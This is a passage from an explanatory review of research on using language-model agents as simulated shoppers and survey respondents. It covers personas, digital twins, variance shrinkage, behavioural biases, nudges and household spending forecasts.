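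The questions about spreading consumption over time bear most directly on the value of money. The models were told that the person was risk averse, with a utility curve of the kind described above, so each extra dollar adds less than the last. But they sometimes used a formula for a straight-line utility curve, in which every dollar adds the same amount. GPT-4o did so 42.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.0%.

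Those models date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's o1-preview, the one built to reason at length before answering, was the most accurate on all 13 elements it attempted, including some on which every other model scored close to chance. Newer reasoning models are much better at mathematics than o1-preview, so they can probably solve exercises like these easily.

A model can get every exercise right and still offer to pay as much for the fourth glass of wine as for the first. The wine prompt describes a customer in a restaurant and does not mention utility, so it gives the model no cue to apply the textbook rule of diminishing marginal utility. A model might also lower its price for each extra unit only because it has recognised a standard economics example, as with demand curves. No published study seems to have given the same model both the exercises and the shopping questions.

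### What a direct test would need

A better version of the wine experiment would stop the number of glasses from revealing the customer's tastes. The prompt could say that the restaurant gave every guest the same number of free glasses that evening, and that the customer drank them. The researcher would vary the number from none to four, keep the persona fixed and ask for the most the customer would pay for one more glass. To check whether the change had worked, the researcher would ask the model separately how much this customer likes wine. If that answer still rose with the number of glasses, the prices would remain in doubt.

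The experiment also needs a good whose value should not decline with each extra unit. To a regular shopper, a fifth $10 supermarket voucher with no expiry date is worth about as much as the first. A model that marks down the fifth voucher as steeply as the fifth glass is applying the rule that extra units are worth less, regardless of what the units are for.

Asking for quantities as well as prices would help. If the customer had to say how many pots of yoghurt it would buy at $2, $1 and 50 cents, one agent's answers would show how it values successive pots. People would have to answer the same questions, because theory predicts only that the price falls, not by how much, and direct human evidence is scarce, as Horowitz, List and McConnell complained in 2007. Without that evidence, nobody can say whether the small drop for yoghurt in 2023 was too small.

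## Does a persona make the agent choose like that kind of person?

A persona only partly makes an agent choose like the kind of person it describes. It changes the agent's choices, often in the expected direction, but how closely they resemble real people's choices depends on what the persona contains. Agents almost always follow a stated motive, such as "You only care about your own payoff". They handle demographic labels, such as an income or a gender, badly. The most elaborate personas contain a real individual's record, such as all of that person's answers to a long survey, but these records improve the agents' predictions much less than one might expect.

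### Stated motives

The price-gouging simulation by Horton and colleagues, discussed earlier, extends a 1986 survey by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which 82% of respondents called a rise from $15 to $20 unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues tested new prices of $16, $20, $40 and $100 with six political identities, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". Left-leaning agents condemned the $20 price every time. Conservative and libertarian agents were more tolerant, although a few conservatives objected to $100.

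GPT-4 had probably seen the original survey in training, so Horton and colleagues also translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write 20 new scenarios, half of them meant to draw different answers. The political order of the ratings stayed the same in the new scenarios. In the translations, liberal agents accepted price rises more readily than moderates did, and conservatives hardly differed from moderates, perhaps because the labels mean different things in other languages. The labels also affected ratings far more than the price did. In the translated version, a socialist agent's rating was 0.60 points below a moderate's on a four-point scale, while raising the price by $10 lowered ratings by less than 0.1 points in every version. Whether real socialists and moderates differ by that much is unknown, because the 1986 survey includes little information about its respondents.

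In the money-splitting games described earlier, agents told to care only about fairness, the total payoff or their own payoff nearly always chose the option that fit that motive. Without a persona, Llama 3 70B tended to favour itself, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total.

People's choices varied much more than the agents' did. In one game, 52% of people chose 400 for each player over a division with a larger total. An agent with a single motive chooses the same side nearly every time, so only a mixture of agents can produce a figure like 52%. For three of the four models, the mixture that Horton and colleagues fitted to the human choices contained no fairness agents, only selfish ones and ones that maximised the total. The variety in this simulated population therefore came from the human data, which determined the share of each type.

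Stated motives have a similar effect on shopping. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of sellers and buyers, a 1% price rise cut purchases by 2.58% among buyers described as price-sensitive and by 0.76% among those described as indifferent to price. This result follows almost directly from the descriptions. A retailer would still need to know how many customers of each type it has.

### Demographic labels

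Market researchers know a customer's income or gender more often than their motives, so Brand and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could reproduce differences between customer groups. They returned to their laptop conjoint study, estimated willingness to pay separately for each group, then added each group's label to the model's prompts. The table compares the lowest and highest income groups.

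| | People, under $50,000 | People, over $150,000 | Model, under $50,000 | Model, over $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one more gigabyte of memory | $17.80 | $19.40 | −$4.40 | $99.60 |
| Value of the MacBook brand | $12.50 | $225.60 | −$2.60 | $722.52 |
| Share who bought nothing | 49% | 47% | 95% | 34% |

Rich and poor respondents valued memory almost equally and declined to buy about equally often, but the model produced a large gap on both. The model correctly valued the MacBook brand more for richer customers, but it overstated the difference and applied the same pattern to features where people showed no difference. As noted earlier, the model's richest customers buy more readily at higher prices, so the calculation of willingness to pay breaks down for them and the resulting dollar amounts mean little.

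For gender, politics and race, the model also put the groups in the right order on the MacBook brand, but not on screen size. For age and education, it got the order wrong on both. Its estimates for storage and memory without any label, reported earlier, were much closer to the human estimates.

Brand and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the human answers, with each respondent's income and gender in the prompt. This improved the average estimates but left little difference between groups. In the human answers, men would have needed a $50 discount to choose the MacBook over the rival laptop, while women would have paid $249 extra. The fine-tuned model estimated that men would pay $45 extra and women $57. Its estimates for the built-in projector ranged only from $170 to $196 across all groups. With 300 respondents, the human figures for each group are imprecise, but some of the differences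 the model missed, including the one between men and women, were statistically significant. Brand and colleagues conclude that the method does not meaningfully estimate differences between groups, and suggest that a firm might have to train a separate model for each customer segment.

Other results with demographic labels are also mixed. The labels made no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo's budget choices in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4o's stated intention to buy varied with age much as people's did, and that agents with money problems were less keen to buy. But when the researchers removed every demographic detail from a Gemini model's prompts, its purchase intentions still had the same mean and standard deviation across surveys as the human ones, so matching those figures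 is not evidence that the personas had any effect.

A direct check is to shuffle the personas, so that each agent answers for the wrong person. *LLM-SAA* (2026) did this for willingness to pay for six products. The mean absolute error was 22.44 with the right persona, 23.11 with someone else's, and 36.01 for random amounts. Nearly all of the improvement over random amounts therefore remained when the persona belonged to the wrong person. Most of the improvement came from the model's tendency, shared with people, to name prices ending in 5 or 0.

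### Records of real people

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, gave models much more detailed personas. They used a survey of 522 Koreans in their thirties, with 65 items on each person's background, cultural tastes, arts education and family. The respondents had said whether they would attend an art exhibition and a concert at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could pay what they wanted, and how much they would then pay. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered the same questions in Korean, each time with one person's survey answers as the persona.

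No model predicted every answer correctly for even 5% of the people. The amounts people named varied widely, while the models' amounts bunched at a few prices. Rewriting the survey answers as a life story made the predictions worse in most cases, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve them.

Choi and colleagues give no baseline without personas, but one can be worked out from their percentages, which are possible only if 409 of the 522 people were willing to attend the concert at a price of their own choosing. Answering yes for everyone would therefore have been right 78% of the time. GPT-4o was right for 57% of people, Qwen for 75% and Llama for 79%. For the exhibition, answering yes for everyone would have been right 63% of the time, and the models were right 63 to 68% of the time.

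The researchers describe the group-level results as reasonable, which seems too favorable. They compared how personal characteristics predicted the models' answers with how they predicted people's answers. The direction of the effect matched for 55 to 66% of characteristics, when chance alone would match about half. The match rose to between 72 and 86% when the researchers added each person's real answers to earlier questions to the conversation, but those answers gave the model part of what it was predicting.

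Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, report a far higher score. They built digital twins of the 200 most active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors, using up to 1,000 posts and comments from each. They tested the twins on 163 posts in which a user compared two options, such as two types of screen panel, and stated a preference. Each twin could draw only on what its user had written before that post. The twins chose the user's preferred option 87.73% of the time, which is 143 cases, although the paper's text gives the count as 149.

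The only baseline is the 50% expected from guessing. A model that knew only which panels monitor enthusiasts generally like might also do well, and Xuan and colleagues do not report how accurate their model was without the posts. They did find that agents without access to the posts answered much alike whoever the customer was. Some of the earlier posts may have stated the preference outright, as when one user had called 4K resolution overrated. Xuan and colleagues never asked the users to make the choices the twins made in the main study. Those choices did not involve prices, so they can't be used to estimate a demand curve.

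The best test of digital twins comes from a panel built for the purpose. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their demographics, personality, mental ability, economic preferences and purchases, over four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. The last session repeated 88 of the questions to measure how consistently people answered them. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's other answers and had it predict those 88.

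Toubia and colleagues scored each prediction by its distance from the person's real answer as a share of the scale, so a guess of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 83% accurate if the person said 5. The twins averaged 71.72%, random answers 59.17%, and the people themselves 81.72% when they answered the questions a second time, so the twins were 88% as accurate as the people. The twins did less well at reproducing the results of experiments. In 11 classic experiments that compare groups who see different versions of a question, ten of the expected effects appeared among the people, and six of those ten appeared among the twins. In five further experiments, where each person answered every version, the twins matched the human result in two.

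Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that most of the twins' 72% accuracy doesn't come from knowledge of the individual. They reconstructed the scoring and compared the twins with a rule that predicts the average human answer to each question for everybody. The rule scored 75.56% and the twins 72.65%. Most people's answers lie fairly close to the average, so a prediction near the average is seldom far wrong. The rule can't replace simulation, because it needs human answers to the same question, but it shows that a high score doesn't require knowing anything about the person.

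Ahn and colleagues also measured how well the twins predicted whether a person would answer above or below the average. Comparing the two sessions, they found that 61% of the variation between people was stable and so, in principle, predictable, while the twins accounted for 5%. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions, such as how much someone likes jazz or cilantro, and a general description of a person gives little information about such things.

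Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same panel to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and varied how much information about each person they put in the prompt. The correlation in the table measures how well the twins distinguished people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
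|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given a person's full record were hardly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, but their answers correlated better with people's real answers. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate themselves 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Twins with only the demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the twins with full records put the two people in the right order. Even so, their answers were on average closer to those of an agent with no persona than to those of the people they represented. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

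Newer models still predict individual purchases poorly. The panel's survey included the 40-product pricing study by Gui and Toubia, and Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used GPT-5.4 nano to predict 30 people's decisions on 20 of the products. With the whole survey record in the prompt, the model was right about 57% of the time in one session and 56% in the other, while the people gave the same answer in both sessions 85% of the time. Larger models reading the full record were not consistently better. Replacing the record with evidence on just two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, raised GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy to between 62 and 63%. Gui and Toubia likewise found in their own test that error rose as they added facts about the shopper.

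*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) likewise finds, across models that include GPT-5.4, that richer personas do not consistently bring simulated results closer to human ones. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from a household panel and found that they did best on questions where people mostly agree and worst on subjective questions where answers vary. Questions about willingness to pay for a brand or a flavour are probably of the subjective kind.

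### The right average and the wrong spread

The twins in the pricing study were barely better than chance at predicting who would buy, but their average demand curve was fairly accurate. Toubia and colleagues report that it sloped down at every positive price, though not at zero, and that it was closer to the human curve than the one from Gui and Toubia's original simulation. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, but the average can still mislead a retailer if the agents are too alike.

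In an invented example, a shop sells 100 units a week at $4. Price-sensitive shoppers, with an elasticity of −3, buy half of them, and loyal shoppers, with an elasticity of −1, buy the other half. If these elasticities hold at every price, doubling the price divides the first group's purchases by eight and the second group's by two. For a set of identical agents with the average elasticity, −2, doubling the price divides purchases by four.

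| Price | Price-sensitive shoppers | Loyal shoppers | All shoppers | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| $4.00 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| $4.40 | 38 | 45 | 83 | 83 |
| $8.00 | 6 | 25 | 31 | 25 |

The agents match the market's response to a 10% price rise very closely, but they underestimate sales at both $8 and $2. At $8 their estimate is a fifth too low, because most of the remaining customers are loyal and care less about price. At $2 they miss the rush of price-sensitive shoppers. The market's elasticity goes from −2.6 at $2 to −1.4 at $8, while the agents' elasticity is −2 at every price.

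Testing discounts on the agents would also mislead the shop. If each unit costs the shop $2, a $1 coupon for the price-sensitive shoppers raises the weekly profit on them from $100 to about $119. In a test on identical agents, the same coupon appears to reduce that profit to $89.

Adding a label for each group doesn't fully solve the problem, because people within a group differ too. Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how much in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built an agent for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey from that person's recorded attributes and values, then compared the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini with the person's own on 15 attitude questions. Among people, the attributes explained 19% of the variance (how spread out the answers are), and the other 81% came from differences between people with the same profile. In the models'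 answers, the variance explained by the profile equaled 62% of the total human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The remaining variance, calculated from the reported figures, was roughly 27% of the human total for Gemini and 17% for GPT-5-mini.

The agents therefore exaggerated the differences between kinds of people and lost most of the differences within each kind. The same pattern appears in the price-gouging simulation, where political labels changed the answers a lot but repeated draws were often identical. The huge gaps between income groups in the untuned laptop results also fit this pattern. A check on total variance could miss the problem, because Gemini's answers had almost 90% of the human variance overall. Sampling the same prompt again did little to help, because repeated draws varied only 12% as much as people who share a profile.

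Suchecki and Florès studied attitudes rather than purchases, but digital twins also give answers that are too alike. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues put the typical standard deviation of the twins' answers in that study at 63% of the human figure.

The same shrinkage in willingness to pay would distort a demand curve even without separate groups. Suppose people's willingness to pay for a product is normally distributed, with a mean of $5 and a standard deviation of $2. At $7, 16% of them buy. If the agents have the same mean but 63% of the standard deviation, only 6% buy. At $5, half buy in both cases, but the elasticity is about −2.0 for people and −3.2 for the agents. If every agent would pay exactly $5, the demand curve becomes a step, like the one Gui and Toubia saw for Coca-Cola.

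One possible cause of this uniformity is the later training that makes models helpful and agreeable. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence that it reduces the diversity of a model's output, but they can't tell from their own data whether it explains their results. In a political survey that Ahn and colleagues re-examined, the answers of GPT-3, which predates such training, varied about as much as people's did. That fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only four questions. Another cause, according to Reusens and colleagues, is that the leading models learn from largely overlapping text. They also note early evidence that shopping agents concentrate their purchases on a few popular products, so some of this uniformity could carry over into real markets if many people delegate their shopping.

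Making agents more varied does not by itself make them more like the people they represent. Fine-tuning the twins on the panel's earlier answers raised the spread of their answers from 63% to 93% of the human figure. But Ahn and colleagues found that the fine-tuned twins explained less of the variation in how particular people differ on particular questions, 1.7% compared with 4.3% before.

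## Do the agents share the biases of human subjects?

Language models share some human biases and lack others, and the pattern depends on the model and the task. This matters because sellers often want to know how people depart from economic theory. Suppose a petrol station charges $50 for a tank paid in cash and $52 by card. It can call the difference a cash discount or a card surcharge. Perfectly rational drivers would ignore the label, but many real drivers resent a surcharge more than they regret missing a discount. A simulation with perfectly rational drivers would miss the effect of the wording, and one with exaggerated biases would overstate it, so neither would help the station choose a label.

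### Sixteen classic questions

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sixteen questions that psychologists had used to document human biases. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and were released between 2022 and 2024. Ten of the questions test beliefs, meaning how someone judges evidence and probability. One of these asks, in effect, whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The other six test preferences, meaning what someone chooses once the facts are clear.

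In one preference question, the subject receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. The subject then imagines receiving $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both cases offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. But most people take the sure amount in the first case and gamble in the second, because they see the first as a choice between gains and the second as a choice between losses.

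Bini and colleagues asked each model every question 100 times. They classed an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility theory (which weighs the utility of each final outcome by its probability) and correct statistics. They classed it as human-like if it matched the most common human bias, and put all other answers in a third category. The table gives the percentage of human-like answers that the four large models gave to the preference questions.

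| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling to avoid a sure loss, as in the example | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Minding a loss more than an equal gain | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Giving too much weight to small chances | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judging each choice in isolation | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Avoiding gambles with unknown odds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
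| Wanting a reward sooner only when it is available now | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

The fourth bias is the closest to shopping. The question that tests it adapts a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people were more willing to drive across town to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 one.

In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question, every answer fell into the same category, much as the simulated populations in the last section answered uniformly. A score of 100 shows only that the model always gave the majority's answer.

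On questions about beliefs, the large models mostly avoided the mistakes people make. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mainly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Three of the ten test whether the subject allows for sample size, which shoppers fail to do when they trust an average rating from five reviews as much as one from 500. A simulated shopper that allows for the number of reviews would be a poor guide to how much a few early five-star ratings influence real shoppers.

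Newer large models gave human-like answers to preference questions more often than their predecessors, by 27 percentage points, and rational answers to belief questions more often, by 41 points. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, large models gave rational answers more often to belief questions, by 24 points, and less often to preference questions, by 33 points. The comparison by size is less reliable because most of the sizes are unofficial estimates, and Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4 without any figure for its size.

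They suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power make its statistical judgments more accurate. They tested neither idea, and all twelve models were trained on human feedback, so its presence alone can't explain the differences. If the trend in beliefs has continued, today's models are even less likely to reproduce human errors of judgment.

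### Asking for a bias, or for none

Prompting changed these biases only slightly in tests by Bini and colleagues. Telling the models to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Telling them to think as a "real-world retail investor" lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by about 4 points but had no detectable effect on the share of human-like answers, which is discouraging for researchers who want to simulate ordinary people.

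Longer instructions did no better. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce the biases. Giving the agents a summary of the best-known research on human biases and telling them to avoid those mistakes lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points compared with the simple rational-investor prompt, and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20 points. The agents may have copied the biases that the summary described.

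Similarly, describing the process behind a series of numbers in more detail made three large models' forecasts of the series more biased, whereas the same detail had made no difference to people.

Horton and colleagues had more success when they gave the model a persona and tested it with lotteries. People tend to pay too much for a small chance of winning and too little for a large one, and the pattern reverses for losses. The economist Ryan Oprea found the same pattern when there was no risk. In one version of his experiment, some of 100 boxes contained $25, and the subject received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other, the subject received the average of all the boxes, so ten full boxes paid $2.50. People misvalued this certain payment in much the same way as the lottery, which Oprea attributes to the difficulty of the calculation.

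Horton and colleagues repeated both versions with five models and a prize of $50. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku made the human errors in both. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the exact average until the prompt added "you are very bad at math". The human pattern was clearest with that addition. Horton and colleagues think the models learned from ordinary writing how people cope with complicated choices.

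The persona worked here because it specified the source of the error. But nobody has compared these agents with real people who are bad at maths, so the agents may exaggerate such people's mistakes.

### Sticking with the status quo

People are more likely to choose an option when it is already in place, which is one reason that subscriptions renew automatically. Horton and colleagues tested whether agents do the same, using a question from 1988 about dividing a road-safety budget between cars and highways. They created 24 agents with different views on the two programmes, offered each agent the same four divisions, and varied which one they described as the current budget.

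All five models favoured whichever division the prompt described as current. The label multiplied the odds of choosing a division by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.1 for DeepSeek, 2.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.4 for GPT-4o. If an agent were otherwise equally likely to choose any of the four divisions, calling one current would raise the chance of choosing it from 25% to 46% with GPT-4 and to 31% with GPT-4o.

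Horton and colleagues write that some models barely show the bias, but this is true only of GPT-4o, and even its bias is statistically clear. They do not compare the size of the models' bias with that of humans, so we can't tell from the experiment which model is the most realistic. In both the OpenAI and the Anthropic pair, the newer model had the weaker bias. This runs against Bini and colleagues' finding that newer models had more human-like preferences.

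### Splitting money with a stranger

*What Do LLMs Want?* by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tests whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, share money fairly. The model divides a pot of money with another player. If the other player rejects the offer, the model keeps everything, so it has no selfish reason to offer anything. Most models still offered close to half, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

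To compare the models with people, Cook and colleagues used a standard formula for dislike of inequality. If the player offers a share p of the pot, its value to the player is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

Here α measures how much the player dislikes having more than the other person, and β how much it dislikes having less. Giving away another 10% of the pot costs the player 10% and narrows the gap by 20%, so apart from random variation, a player with α above 0.5 splits the pot equally and one with α below 0.5 keeps it all. Cook and colleagues report their estimates as logarithms. Converted, α is 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the other models except Gemma 3. Its α could not be estimated because its answers never varied. The human figure, from a review of many experiments, is about 0.42, though people differ and those with a higher α share.

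Some of the apparent generosity could come from the model confusing this game with the ultimatum game, rather than from fairness. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of that size. That reason applies to the ultimatum game, in which a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing.

Mistral Small 3.2's offers depended heavily on the role the prompt gave it. It recommended offering about 6% of the pot when it advised the player who divides the money, but offered about 51% when told to be that player in the same game. Findings about shopping assistants may therefore be weak evidence about simulated shoppers.

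Personas changed the models' offers much less. Cook and colleagues gave the models 60 detailed descriptions of imaginary Americans, including age, job, education and character. Differences between these personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% for any other model. One Mistral model, given an accountant persona, still offered 45% and justified the offer by saying that accountants value balance.

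Reframing the game worked far better. Cook and colleagues rewrote it as a currency trade with the same payoffs, in which a trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer. Offers fell towards zero in most cases, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. Cook and colleagues think this worked partly because the models no longer connected the problem with published research on sharing. A human trader would be unlikely to offer a pointless discount either, and people also share less with distant or anonymous partners. The shift therefore doesn't show that the models differ from people, but it does mean that a fairness estimate from one scenario can't be applied to another.

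### Impatience

How people respond to offers such as "buy now, pay later" depends on how much they prefer having money or goods today. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between smaller rewards sooner and larger ones later. Both models were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier reward however large the later one was. GPT-4 took the amounts into account but discounted later rewards considerably more than people do. Both models were more patient in German and Mandarin, which often refer to the future without a future tense. Asking the models to explain their choices narrowed the gap with people but did not close it. In the budget experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), by contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed almost indifferent to timing.

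Cook and colleagues estimated patience from a job search. Each day, the agent could accept a wage for life or collect unemployment benefit and wait for a better offer. The average daily discount factors, meaning the value today of a dollar received tomorrow, were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, a dollar due in a week is worth 21 cents today, so these agents were far more impatient than almost any real person.

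These estimates probably don't measure a stable trait. Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor was 0.64 in the job search but about 0.18 when the same problem was about holding or selling a financial asset. Phi 4's rose from 0.20 with the job to 0.58 with the asset. Most of the models also accepted some wages below the benefit they were already receiving, which is a mistake at any level of patience.

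### A game with few imitators

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tested whether models reproduce the spread of human answers in a game where two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People typically ask for 17, which takes three steps of this reasoning.

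Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024. GPT-4 and the other advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's answers covered the whole range and varied more than people's. None of the eight distributions matched that of the 108 people in the original experiment.

Gao and colleagues then tried most of the usual remedies: asking for step-by-step reasoning, telling the model to act as a human, changing the language, and supplying examples of human answers. The examples helped a little. Only GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on human results, matched the human distribution, and they think it was merely copying those results. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on a large collection of human experiments, also failed to match it.

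In better-known guessing games that test the same skill, language models reason at least as deeply as people. Gao and colleagues found that the models could recite the rules of those games almost perfectly, but not the rules of this one. Some of the models' earlier success may therefore come from memory, so a simulated shopper that behaves like people in a famous experiment may not do so when it is used to test a new product.

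### Nudges

A nudge changes how a seller presents the options without removing any, for example by marking one as the default or labelling it a best seller. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight models with people in a game about choosing a basket of prizes. The contents of the baskets start hidden, and the player spends points to uncover them.

When the game offered one basket as the default, people ended up with it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it had no label. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the default every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did. Taking the default was reasonable because it saved the cost of looking. The three models that always took it earned about 180 points on average, against 175 for people, a difference that could be due to chance.

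The models overreacted more clearly to suggestions. When the game recommended a basket at the start, people chose it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99% of the time. When the recommendation came after the player had already chosen, most models followed it more often than people did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini followed it less than half as often as people. Adding examples of human play to the prompt brought some models closer to people in how much they uncovered, but did not eliminate the models' oversensitivity to nudges.

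Results on real product pages are more mixed. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two similar products in an online shop and added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of them. Thirty people each made 50 choices of the same kind. The added line made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Eight models responded more strongly than people did, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had the largest effect at 37 points, and GPT-5 at 13. The other nine responded less, so the paper's claim that agents exceed human susceptibility on every measure is too strong.

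The gap between models and people was much wider for customer ratings. A higher rating made people 5 points more likely to choose a product, an effect too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. It made all but two of the models between 21 and 81 points more likely to choose it. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the added line shifted GPT-4o's choices by 62 points and GPT-5's by 53. People did not take part in that version, so those figures can't be compared with the 9.9 points measured in people.

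As in the hotel experiments, the models were shopping for a user rather than imitating one, and one sentence about that user could also greatly change the effect. The effect nearly disappeared when the models were told that the user did not trust expert recommendations, and it determined almost every choice when they were told that the user valued such recommendations highly.

### Does the error run in one direction?

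Researchers can't scale the agents' biases down to human levels by a fixed amount, because the same model can show a much stronger bias in one experiment than in another. GPT-4o was the least attached to the status quo of the five models that Horton and colleagues tested, yet it accepted every default in the basket game. Economists often treat attachment to the status quo and acceptance of defaults as versions of the same human habit. A company that used GPT-4o to study automatic renewal could conclude from the first experiment that few customers would stay out of inertia, and from the second that all of them would.

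The models' errors tend to be all-or-nothing. Many models gave the same answer nearly every time, or let one detail such as a rating decide it, where people are divided. That answer was sometimes the one most people chose, sometimes the textbook answer and sometimes neither, and it could change when the researcher rewrote the scene. GPT-5, from 2025 and the newest model in these experiments, followed ratings far more than people did (62 points against 5), but its response to the added sales line was close to theirs.

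## Can they predict how real households spend?

The best language models predict household spending and income somewhat better than a forecast that nothing will change, but not as well as an ordinary statistical method trained on survey data. They also predict that people will spend far more of a lasting rise in income than people say they would. Most of the evidence comes from repeated surveys of the same families' income and spending.

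### Forecasting the next interview

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) turns six American surveys into 32 forecasting tasks on spending, income, work, housing and economic expectations. In a typical spending task, the prompt assigns the model the role of household head and lists the household's age, education, region and income, its spending in up to three earlier quarters, and recent inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The model has to predict what the household reported at the next interview.

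One of their examples is a 72-year-old woman who lives alone. She spent $2,135, $22,364 and $4,527 in three successive quarters, and almost all of the increase in the second was spending on durable goods, perhaps a car. She spent $4,824 in the next quarter, so a forecast of no change would have been $297 too low. The same forecast made a quarter earlier would have been almost $18,000 too high.

Huang and colleagues divided each model's average error by the error of the no-change forecast for the same households. A relative error of 0.9 means the model's average error was 10% smaller than that forecast's, and anything above 1 means the model did worse than assuming no change. They also tested gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. They trained the trees separately for each task on up to 400,000 past records,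 while the language models had no such training.

The table gives relative errors for the trees and six of the 13 language models on the 18 tasks with numerical answers. The last column covers tasks that add a policy, a shock or a hypothetical change, such as a tax rebate or a lost job.

| Forecaster | All numerical tasks | Ordinary tasks | Policy and shock tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.811 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
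| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.878 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.910 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 astra | 0.915 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.007 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.304 | 1.14 | 1.43 |

Fable 5.1 removed about 12% of the no-change error, and the trees removed 19%. On the nine tasks about consumption and saving, GPT-6 astra did best among the language models, but the trees still did much better. Anyone who has thousands of survey records would do better to train the trees. Language models are more useful where no records exist, as with a policy nobody has tried.

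*SocioVerse* (2025) simulated a national survey of spending in 31 regions with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. All five were most accurate on daily necessities and least accurate on housing, where the error was 7 to 18 times as large. The error may be larger partly because housing takes a large share of most budgets.

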